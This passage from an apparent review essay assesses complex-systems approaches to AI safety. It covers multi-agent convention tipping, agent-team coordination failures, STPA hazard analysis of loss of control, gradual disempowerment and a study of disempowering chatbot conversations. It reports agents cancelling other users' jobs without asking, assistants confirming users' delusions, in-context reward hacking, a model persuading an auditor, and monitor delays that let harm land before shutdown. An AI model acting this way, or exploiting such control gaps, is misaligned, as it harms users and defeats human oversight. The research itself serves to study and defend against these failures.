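A version with only two letters, Q and M, gave the more surprising result. Llama 3 agents chose M 48.7% of the time when they had no memory of earlier play, but all 40 groups of them settled on M. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents settled on M in 26 of 40 runs. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so the evidence of a group bias is weaker for Claude.

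To find the source of the bias, Flint Ashery and colleagues gave single Llama 3.1 agents particular memories. An agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters in its memory were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time, whereas an unbiased agent would have chosen Q 85% of the time. By the third interaction, such differences had raised the overall share of M to 56%. This small lead grew because agents almost always repeated a letter that had just succeeded.

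A standard test with a blank memory would therefore have missed the bias, but testing a single agent with pairs of mirror-image memories could have revealed it. The explanation is reductionist because it combines each agent's responses with the rule that pairs agents up.

### How many agents it takes to flip a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the other letter. Earlier theoretical models had put the committed minority needed to overturn a convention at between 10% and 40% of the group, and an experiment with people had put it at 25%. The numbers of committed agents that language models required give these percentages:

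| Model | To overturn M, the favoured letter | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 67% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.5% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 21% |

Only three of the eight figures fall within the theoretical range. Each figure comes from three to ten runs with one pair of letters, so the exact values are uncertain. But the differences are large enough to show that a developer has to measure the threshold for each model and convention, rather than take it from theory or from experiments on people.

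Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that the conventions were spontaneous. They argued that the game's rules make agents likely to repeat a successful word. They also asked 14 models about the instructions, and most identified a coordination game, gave the best move after a success and predicted that the players would reach agreement. The models might just be reproducing training data about such games.

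Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models they questioned all responded as if they were playing against one opponent. If agents had rigidly kept to their first successful word, different pairs would have settled on different words and the group could not have agreed. Knowledge of the game also doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. The reply is convincing about the bias and the thresholds. The objection is more serious for researchers who use models as stand-ins for people. A damaging convention among AI traders would do the same harm whether or not they had learned the pattern from a textbook.

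Later work made more use of the mathematics of complex systems. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, grouped agents by what they remember. If xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and p is the share of committed agents, a settled group satisfies

xₖ = Σ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j) + p Σ xᵢQₖ(i)

The sums run over the memories of uncommitted agents. Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent ends up with memory k when agents with memories i and j meet, and Qₖ(i) is the same probability when an agent with memory i meets a committed agent. The equation reproduced the thresholds found in simulations of large groups, but it is unreliable for small groups because chance affects them too much. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) also found that simulations match such predictions only above a critical group size.

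Flint and colleagues used the thresholds for every pair of conventions to look for indirect attacks. An attacker who cannot move a group directly from A to B may be able to move it from A to C and then to B, with fewer committed agents. Fewer than one in ten routes through a single intermediate convention reduced the total number of committed agents required. But some indirect routes led to conventions that no committed group could impose directly, so a company that tested only direct attacks could overestimate its security. The conventions were harmless labels, and nobody knows whether safety rules would behave the same way.

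*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) uses a simpler model, which physicists developed for magnets. Let m be the state of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone chooses B to 1 if everyone chooses A. In the usual form of the model, the probability that an agent chooses A is

P = ½(1 + tanh(βm + h))

where β is the pull of the majority and h is the agent's own leaning. Suppose β is 2 and h is −0.3. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A only 35% of the time. But if more than about 66% of the group starts with A, the share climbs to 95% and stays there, and if fewer do, it falls to about 1%. If h is −0.6 instead, even a unanimous group cannot hold on to A. The change is abrupt as h varies, so this is a phase transition.

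Measurements on three models, in groups of 20 to 500, fitted the curve at every size. As groups grew, the pull of the majority (β) stayed about the same or increased, while the individual leaning (h) shrank, so larger groups may be slightly more likely to keep an opinion that their members would reject alone. This comes close to Martijn's standard of beating a rival model, which here is the assumption that a group will do what its members do separately. A developer could estimate β and h by showing an agent different majorities, then calculate which bad outcomes a group could get stuck in.

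### A measure of coordination

Developers often attribute the success of a team of AI agents to the whole being greater than the sum of its parts. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested for this with a guessing game in which ten agents each name a number and the total must match a hidden target. The agents cannot see one another's guesses and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 5, the total jumps by 50, so agents that react identically tend to overshoot.

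One of Riedl's measures uses mutual information, I, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If V is the group's error and Xₖ is agent k's guess, then

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

S is positive when the group's error predicts its own future better than the summed contributions of the separate guesses do. Suppose two agents each show a random 0 or 1 every round, but whether they match never changes. Neither digit alone predicts whether they will match in the next round, but the two together predict it perfectly, so S is 1. If both agents keep repeating the same digit, each one alone predicts the group's next digit, and S is 1 − 2 = −1.

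Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under three conditions: plain instructions, plain instructions plus a personality for each agent, and both of these plus an instruction to think about what the others might do. S was typically above zero in all three conditions. The guesses of agents taken three at a time reliably predicted the group's next error only when the agents had the extra instruction.

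*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents this measure as a way to test whether emergence in a group is genuine. The measure required ideas from complexity science, and comparing scores could not have replaced it. It is less useful to developers, who cannot yet use it to determine whether their own team of agents is coordinating. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance test for S, fewer than chance alone should produce, so the evidence comes from pooling many groups. Success rates also did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

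### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, a manager and eight programmers. In one task, each had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500 and a missed case was fatal. Their instructions were that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000.

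No program could meet both the safety and cost goals, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money. There were 28 cases among the 100 test patients, and treating 27 people would bring the average cost to $1,445, which was over budget. A program that stayed within the budget could treat only 14 people, so it would miss at least half the cases.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Neither a good result from a single agent nor a good result from a team on another task predicted how a team would do.

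Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help because others are present. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, the single agent had an average advantage of 24 points over the team. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the advantage to 4 points. The model reading the transcripts had to quote evidence, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which might have influenced its judgements. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

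Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Teams did not consistently improve when agents reviewed one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. Telling every programmer they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap on the sepsis task. The best remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. This brought teams back to the single agent's level on the sepsis task and close to it on the news task, except with Opus 4.6.

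This is among the most useful results in the area, but complexity science contributed little to it. The explanation came from social psychology, and the method was a controlled comparison followed by a regression. Complex-systems thinking gives a reason to test the team as well as its members, but it doesn't predict that a safety lead would work better than eight reviewers. All the models were Anthropic's, so a company using other models would have to repeat the comparison.

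### Agents that serve different people

In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent worked for a different user and had no goal in common with the others. The agents shared a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar or a group order. Paliskara and colleagues compared teams of agents that could message one another with a single agent that served all the users. The percentages below measure the value of the work completed or, for the clinic, the share of urgent patients seen on time without another patient permanently losing their appointment.

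| Setting | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software queue | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Software queue | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, the single agent also honoured a particular user's request about twice as often. The single agent could do each job fairly well, so testing it alone would not have revealed the problem.

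The causes varied. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, although the larger teams also had different jobs. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or cut back other users' jobs without asking, yet runs with this interference usually scored higher. In the group orders, an agent often checked out before reading a message already waiting for it. More communication did not always help, since Opus 5 agents at the clinic did better when they could not message one another directly and relied on shared notes.

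No single remedy worked everywhere. Telling a lead agent to put the most valuable jobs first helped teams share the computing budget, and teams of four and eight then did better than the single agent. In the group orders, giving a lead sole control of checkout did no better than rerunning the failed attempts, but blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages recovered 73% of Opus 5's failures, compared with 46% for a plain rerun. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised success to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5. A developer can act on each of these results, provided somebody controls the shared platform. They came from reading transcripts and changing one thing at a time, without any special theory of complex systems.

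Another problem is that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a swarm in which 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code exactly the same name. In another experiment, agents competing for a limited job queue each had a reason to ask often, and together they sent so many repeated requests that the queue became almost useless. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

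Groups of AI agents can coordinate poorly even when each agent has good information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents choosing between two services, A and B, after learning that A had started working again. They could complete eight jobs only if some of them chose B. With identical instructions and no view of one another's choices, they sometimes all chose A. If each had chosen A with a probability of 0.81, they would have completed about 7.3 jobs on average, more than when they all chose A. In a test of a single agent, choosing A would have counted as correct.

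### What official guidance asks for

Governments have begun to ask for tests of groups of AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) had more than 100 contributors and includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. One of its ten principles is "multi-agent stability", meaning resilience to failures that arise from interaction, such as feedback loops and cascades. Under this principle, developers should work out how errors could spread and accumulate, and companies that deploy agents should test for behaviour that emerges when the agents interact, even if each has passed its own safety evaluation.

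The companion report cites similar concerns in guidance from the United States, China and Singapore. It also cites Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires protection against feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Regulators will have to decide whether adapting through context counts as learning.

Companies can act on the principle by running tests they might otherwise skip. But it doesn't specify how many agents or rounds of feedback to include, or what result should delay a release, and multi-agent security is still immature, according to the companion report. The experiments suggest that companies should at least run the same task with one agent and with the planned team, repeat it at several team sizes, and include some agents that are committed to a bad outcome. These tests would still not cover harm that spreads through society to people who never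 used an agent, which the companion report leaves for later research. Such harm could include gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over people's roles.

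## Hazard analysis and society-wide risk

Experiments on groups of AI agents leave out most of the people around those agents. Whether an AI agent does serious harm also depends on who can stop it, how soon they learn that something is wrong and whether their employer lets them act. Complex-systems work on organisations and societies ranges from a step-by-step engineering procedure to an argument about humanity's long-term influence, and it gets harder to test as the system being studied gets larger.

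### A procedure for finding hazards

The engineering procedure is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed. Older methods mostly divide a system into components, ask how each could fail and trace the consequences. Leveson and Thomas object in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) that accidents can happen without any component failing. For example, the Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, so that the software could switch off the descent engines. But unfolding the legs also set off the sensors, and the software switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface. This sensor noise was normal, and the software followed its requirements, which didn't mention the noise.

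STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is any person, team or program that gives commands, and it relies on feedback about their effects. The analyst takes five steps:

1. List the losses that the people responsible for the system would find unacceptable.
2. List the hazards, meaning states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions.
3. Draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what feedback they get.
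4. Find the unsafe control actions. For each command, ask whether a hazard could follow if the controller does not give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time or applies it for the wrong length of time.
5. Work out causal scenarios that explain why each unsafe action might happen, and write requirements to prevent them.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One line of their analysis runs as follows:

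| Step | Coding agent |
|---|---|
| Loss | People lose control of the company's code or internal infrastructure. |
| Hazard | The safeguards do not match what the model can actually do. |
| Control structure | A safety team oversees the engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and the agent changes the code. |
| Unsafe control action | The safety team stops the agent too late, after it has already produced harmful output. |
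| Causal scenarios | The warning sits in a queue, or the team sees the problem but the company's approval process takes too long. |

These scenarios lead to a requirement that a company can check. If a warning takes time w to arrive, a decision takes d and the stop command takes s, the company needs

w + d + s < h

where h is the time the agent needs to do serious harm. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is short enough, given how fast agents act. Suppose the decision takes another 15 minutes, the command takes one, and the agent can get a harmful change into live code in 20. The stop command will then always come too late, even if the monitor catches every case and the team never makes a mistake. A more accurate monitor would not help, and neither would faster approval alone. The company would have to hold each change back until the monitor had reported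 on it.

STPA is a method that other teams can follow, but not a measurement, because Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures and list different hazards. They also used language models to suggest causal scenarios, which may have skewed the list. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) responds to that problem by applying STPA to AI-assisted safety tools. One hazard it identifies is a tool emailing out its report before errors in the analysis are resolved. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the steps to systems trained by reinforcement learning.

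### What STPA found, and how anyone could tell

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) studied the risk of an AI agent leaking a company's secret code while doing research inside the company. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this situation, meaning a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. Mylius listed 18 hazards, focused on one, and worked out causes for four unsafe control actions.

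Several of the causes involved people and organizations rather than faults in the model or the software. Managers might delay a shutdown to finish important research, and the security staff might lack the authority to overrule them. An agent might persuade a human auditor that suspicious work is fine. Another cause was purely technical. A command to clear the agent's memory fails, and nothing checks whether it worked.

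Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. However, he did the analysis himself and compared it with the safety case sketch, which was never meant to be exhaustive, so a cause's absence from the sketch doesn't show that another method failed to find it. No second team spent the same time analysing the same system in an ordinary workshop, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found similar causes. An experienced safety manager would probably have thought of commercial pressure without STPA. STPA's benefit is more likely to be coverage. His control actions are numbered up to at least 24, and asking four questions about each gives at least 96 questions, some of which nobody would otherwise have asked.

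*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a stricter test, involving specialists from NASA, the UN's aviation agency and the American, European and Brazilian aviation authorities. The specialists applied STPA to real systems that had already been through standard safety assessments, and learned only afterwards what had gone wrong with those systems in use. They had found real flaws that independent teams using standard methods had overlooked.

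Hiding the outcomes makes this much better evidence than a comparison with a sketch. But Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors. Some of the findings are also only the participants' opinions. For example, most of them believed STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably. Teikari, who reviewed hazard analysis methods for the nuclear industry, also reported that in some systems STPA had found faults that older methods had missed.

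Leveson and Thomas go further and say that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods did and more. This is impressive only if the extra scenarios are useful. Suppose a system has ten real flaws. One team lists 60 scenarios that include six of them, and another lists 600 that include eight. The second team finds more flaws, but it also gives the engineers 592 scenarios to check that reveal no real flaw.

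An AI company could copy the aviation test by giving two teams the same amount of time and the same description of a past deployment, without the record of what went wrong. One team would use STPA and the other would use the company's usual process. This need not take much staff time. In a Google pilot, two engineers worked part-time for five months, and Google concluded that finding the same defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

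Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. In the first, they treated published safety frameworks as design documents and found that the frameworks name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can restrict it. A company could refute this finding for its own framework by pointing to the missing role. In the second, they looked for ways that safeguards could weaken without any single failure. For example, an agent writes code and tests that later agents and reviewers use as their standard of what is normal. If the first agent has a consistent bias, the tests that should catch that bias may come to share it. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they have not confirmed that this happens. The method also assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to get around the safeguards, so it does not cover a model that tries to.

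### The Prague group's missing mathematics

Kulveit and Gavenčiak hoped to go beyond such procedures and develop new mathematics. Game theory mostly describes agents on the same level, such as two rival companies. In 2022, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group called for a "vertical game theory" of composite agents and their parts, a subject it calls hierarchical agency. A cult, for example, may become better at pursuing its aims by making its followers worse at pursuing theirs. Social choice theory, which covers voting, describes how individual preferences combine into a group's preference but not how the group changes its members. Models of markets and traders describe influence in both directions, but only for a few kinds of interaction.

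Two and a half years later, this theory still did not exist. Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), wrote that several attempts at an introduction had ended up in "perpetual draft form", so he explained the idea to Claude and published the conversation. He called the lack of a good formalism a critical gap in AI safety, but he did propose treating a group as an agent when doing so helps to predict what the group will do. Researchers could test this criterion by comparing how well a company's goals and its employees' incentives each predict its behaviour.

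The slow progress may partly reflect a lack of people. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* lists hierarchical agency under a wider research agenda that has the equivalent of only five to ten full-time staff. It is also possible that no single formalism will work. Economists and political scientists use mathematics for parts of their subjects but rely on several other tools to study the whole.

The group's second project concerned people whose own desires conflict. Its announcement describes a person as a set of parts with different desires and a rule for combining them. Suppose two parts of a student prefer going to a party by one point each, and a third prefers studying by five points. The party wins by two to one if the parts vote, but studying wins by five to two if their points are added. An AI system that is "aligned with the student" could therefore recommend either. It could also make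 its task easier by talking the third part out of wanting to study, so that all three agree. The group warned that aligned AI systems might have an incentive to pressure people in this way. The model makes the problem clear, but the announcement does not specify which rule the AI should use.

The third project was about ecosystems of AI services in which no single system is powerful enough to take over. The group planned to study what kinds of system would survive in such an ecosystem and whether patterns of cooperation could start to pursue goals of their own. Its best-known later work, on gradual disempowerment, continues this interest in whole societies, but it is a verbal argument rather than a formal theory. The group does have mathematical tools to draw on, as its university page, *Natural and artificial intelligence*, lists information theory and complex network theory among its sources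 of methods.

### Which boundary matters most

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected forcefully to the 2022 announcement. He argued that the boundary between developers and a single AI is far more difficult and more lethal than any other, and different in kind. He granted that an employee might sell a laboratory's code to a rival, with terrible results, but said the skills needed to prevent that have nothing in common with those needed to build a very powerful AI that does not kill everyone. He suspected that people were moving to problems that looked easier, then drawing diagrams that made these seem related to the hard one. He did not oppose all governance work, but he thought it could not succeed without a technical solution.

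Kulveit replied that they disagreed mainly about whether AI will improve continuously. If it does, he argued, even the most powerful system would be much weaker than the rest of the world combined, and the rest of the world would resist a takeover. AI would also have changed politics, and would be doing much of the alignment research, before the most dangerous systems arrived. Another reply in defence of the agenda was that focusing on one boundary assumes we know what successful alignment would be.

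Another commenter pointed out that Kulveit's "continuity" combines several claims that need not be true together. For example, AI might improve slowly even if two very similar models can behave very differently. Slow progress also doesn't guarantee models that are capable enough to help with alignment but too weak to be dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Kulveit could both be right, because the hardest problem can still depend on the others. In Mylius's scenario, commercial pressure inside the company delays a shutdown and so defeats a technical safeguard, which supports Kulveit's view that the problems interact. But the remedy is to give the security staff more authority, and that wouldn't help anyone learn how to give a model safe goals, which supports Yudkowsky's point about skills. The interaction is a good reason to consider the boundaries together when designing safeguards, but a much weaker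 reason to expect one body of mathematics to cover them all.

California requires frontier developers to publish frameworks for assessing catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and the EU's code of practice requires them to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. Yudkowsky also dismissed getting major governments on board as politically unrealistic, but these requirements make that look too pessimistic, at least on disclosure. Carlucci and colleagues say, however, that neither California nor the EU defines loss of control precisely enough for consistent oversight.

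### The argument for gradual disempowerment

In 2025, Kulveit and several co-authors argued that people could lose their influence over society even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Their argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create.
2. AI will become able to do most of these things better or more cheaply.
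3. Competition will push companies and governments to replace people with AI, even where their leaders would rather not.
4. As institutions come to need people less, they will respond to people less.
5. Losses in one area will weaken people's defences in the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
6. People could therefore lose most of their influence, perhaps permanently.

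The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which simple arithmetic makes plausible. If 80% of a government's revenue depends on people's work, a strike that stops half of that work costs the government 40% of its revenue. If AI companies pay most of the tax and only 10% of revenue depends on people's work, the same strike costs it 5%, so the government can ignore the strikers much more easily.

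But governments also respond to people for reasons other than needing their labour. Politicians compete for pensioners' votes, though pensioners do not usually work. Norway gets a large share of its revenue from oil and is still a democracy. A supporter of the argument can reply that Norway's police, judges and soldiers are all people, who might refuse to help a government that cancelled elections. If AI could do those jobs too, this protection would disappear. Today's oil-rich countries, democratic or not, are therefore a poor test of the argument.

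People might also notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and his co-authors answer with the fifth step, since the state and culture that people would use to protect their economic power would also be under pressure. This is a real difficulty, but AI could also help people defend that power. An assistant that faithfully serves a citizen could explain a proposed law or help organise opposition to it. The argument does not establish which effect would be larger.

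A third response is to accept the loss of influence and try to ensure that the future is still good for people. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* presents this as the alternative to keeping effective control of systems that outperform people at nearly everything. It describes securing a good future without control as possible but extremely hard. People who gave up control would have no way to correct a mistake later.

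*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* makes the opposite criticism, that existing versions of the argument are too optimistic. Because they assume that society can still think and function well enough, they may miss an earlier breakdown. The essay synthesizes other people's work and presents no new evidence.

The fourth step does make a testable prediction. Researchers could track how closely government policy follows public opinion in countries where AI replaces workers at different speeds. If policy followed opinion just as closely where AI had replaced the most workers, after allowing for differences in wealth and political institutions, this would count against the argument. Supporters could reply that the link between policy and opinion would weaken later, but they would then need to say how many workers AI must replace before it does.

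### What 1.5 million conversations can measure

The largest attempt at measurement focuses on individuals. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, including Raymond Douglas of the Prague group, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values.

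Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic has mild potential to distort the user's view of reality, while confirming a delusion about a government plot has severe potential.

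| Measure | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that beliefs had actually been distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily at that rate. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% about software. In the worst cases, the assistant repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted, or wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. Some users later regretted sending messages the assistant had written.

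The ratings are less precise than the percentages suggest. More than 95% of them were within one level of a human's rating, but a moderate case rated as severe would also pass that check. Rare categories are especially sensitive to such errors. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, that would add about 0.05 percentage points, which is most of the reported figure. The percentages could also be too low, because the filter removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, and people who regret following the assistant's advice may never go back and say so.

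The results suggest that a developer could make the problem worse by training on short-term approval. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model and found that it sometimes favoured the more disempowering answer. In conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unknown, and may just be a change in who gave feedback.

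This usefully measures harm to individuals, but it hardly tests the argument about society. An accountant whose employer replaces her with AI may have excellent conversations with an assistant, hold accurate beliefs and act on her own values, yet lose the influence that came with her job. Sharma and colleagues deliberately exclude such cases. Their definition of situational disempowerment does not include living in a world that ignores your values, and they describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive.

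Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone before AI can replace people entirely. If the people in those teams let the AI make their value judgements, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be in charge. To test this, researchers could give similar decisions to people with and without an AI assistant, then ask them weeks later whether they still endorse their choices. Measuring structural loss of human influence would require different figures, such as the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, or how often an organisation's staff can overrule an AI recommendation and have their decision stand.

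### Proposals that a regulator could adopt

Some legal scholars have used complexity theory to recommend rules for AI. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* proposes that regulators should be able to act early and at scale, that rules should adapt to new information, and that regulators should sometimes act on less evidence than they usually require. The most specific suggestion, which falls under the third proposal, is that regulators may need to change safety standards before final results are in if interim results from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) show dangerous capabilities.

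Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen justify this by arguing that the costs of delay can multiply, while the costs of acting early often only add up. Suppose a suspected flaw, if real, has caused £1 million of damage so far, and the total doubles every week. Final results will take eight weeks, when the total would reach £256 million. Extra safeguards would prevent all further damage and cost £2 million a week, or £16 million over the period. Acting at once is then worthwhile if the chance that the flaw is real is more than about 6%. But if the damage grew by only £1 million a week, waiting would cost at most £8 million, and the safeguards would not be worth their cost even if the flaw were certain.

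The advice therefore depends on how fast harm spreads, which we can't work out just from knowing that AI is a complex system. A regulator could adopt the rule about interim results, but would first have to decide which capabilities count, how bad a result must be to trigger the extra safeguards, and how long those safeguards should last. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen acknowledge that their thresholds need more work in specific settings.

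Their other two proposals would change less. Acting early and at scale requires money and staff, but they do not say how much. On adaptation, they note that the EU's AI Act does not specify what information would lead regulators to add a system to its high-risk list. They think this may be an advantage, because detailed rules cannot anticipate everything. That is a reasonable defence of the current law, but it gives regulators nothing new to do.

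Two other papers are harder to put into practice. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends steering AI away from "harmful attractors", bad states that a system tends to settle into, but a regulator would need a way to identify them. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) is more practical because it names methods, including mapping a system's structure and simulating a policy before adopting it. These methods come from work on education, and a regulator would still have to build and check a model of the AI industry.

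The proposal that is easiest to adopt comes from hazard analysis. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that AI companies regularly report how long they take to act on a warning, how many exceptions to the safety rules are in force and how old they are, and how much code agents submit compared with what reviewers can handle. The public would see summaries, and an auditor would see the full figures in confidence, because some of them could help an attacker. Two auditors with access to the same records should get about the same numbers, and they can use them to find problems that don't show up in a written policy. If agents submit 400 changes a day and reviewers have time to check 100 properly, at least 300 a day are going through without a proper check or waiting in a growing queue, even if the policy says that a person reviews every change.

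## How much of this research the framing can take credit for

Research on feedback loops, hazards and the internal workings of networks has produced some results that developers can use. These results count in favour of the complex-systems framing only if it helped produce them. A framing motivated a piece of research if the work would have been less likely, later or different without it. If there was a 70% chance that another group would have published much the same result within a year, the framing added at most 30 percentage points to the chance of having the result by then, even if the researchers credit the framing.

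Nobody can rerun history without the complex-systems framing, so any evidence that it led to this research is indirect. Researchers may say that complexity science motivated them, which is more convincing if they said so before they had results. They may have taken their method from complexity science, although physicists and statisticians use many of the same tools. The best evidence is a hypothesis that follows from the framing but not from rival views, because a researcher with a rival view would have had no reason to test it.

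### Where the theory supplied the hypothesis

Computational mechanics has the strongest claim to credit. Shai and colleagues took their method from that theory, as they acknowledge in their paper. Their hypothesis also differed from two common views of language models: that a model is a "stochastic parrot" that repeats likely sequences of words, and that it contains a model of whatever produced its training data.

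In the main experiment, a process with three hidden states produced the data. Someone who held the parrot view would have had no reason to look for those states inside the network, while someone who held the other view might have looked for three clusters of activity, one for each state. But in computational mechanics, even an observer who knows exactly how the process works has to infer which state it is in. Shai and colleagues therefore looked for every degree of uncertainty between the three states, which is how they found the fractal. Without the theory, they would probably have run a different experiment.

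### Ideas that other people also had

The argument about gradual loss of human influence also has a well-documented connection to complex systems. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group formed in 2022 around the idea that alignment problems at different boundaries affect one another. In a May 2024 interview, Filan introduced Kulveit as someone who works on complex systems made up of humans and AIs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) appeared eight months later and described the task as aligning "one or several complex systems" that might drift away from human interests, so the motive clearly came before the paper.

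Kulveit and colleagues argue in words, mostly from economics and political science, and their method did not come from complexity science. For example, they note that about 60% of US economic output has gone to workers for over a century, so AI that replaces workers would cut off most people's main source of income and influence. They mention complexity science as one of several fields that future research might draw on.

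Somebody would almost certainly have given this warning without the Prague group, because many other people had also reached parts of the conclusion. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered in 2018 whether competition from AI could make basic necessities unaffordable for people. In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which society gets better at pursuing whatever it can measure. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell wrote in 2023 about automated companies that trade mainly with one another until they have no incentive to protect people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) lists further 2025 accounts of gradual disempowerment, by Krook, by Kasirzadeh, and by Ishizaki and Sugiyama.

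Kulveit and colleagues added an account of how the economy, culture and the state affect one another, where earlier work had mostly treated them separately. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This economic remedy protects people from poverty but weakens their political power, because they now depend on the state for money and the state no longer depends on them for taxes. The group's starting point in 2022 would lead someone to look for this kind of effect, so the framing deserves partial credit.

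The framing also deserves partial credit, on thinner evidence, for work on in-context reward hacking, in which a deployed model pursues a flawed goal harder as it receives feedback. Steinhardt warned about feedback loops in his 2023 essay on complex systems and co-wrote the experiments a year later. The hypothesis that harm can build up over repeated rounds and be absent from a one-round test also fits the framing. But researchers had studied loops between recommendation algorithms and their users for years, reward hacking was already a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, and running a test for more rounds takes no special theory. The framing may have led to this work sooner, or Steinhardt may have been interested in feedback loops anyway.

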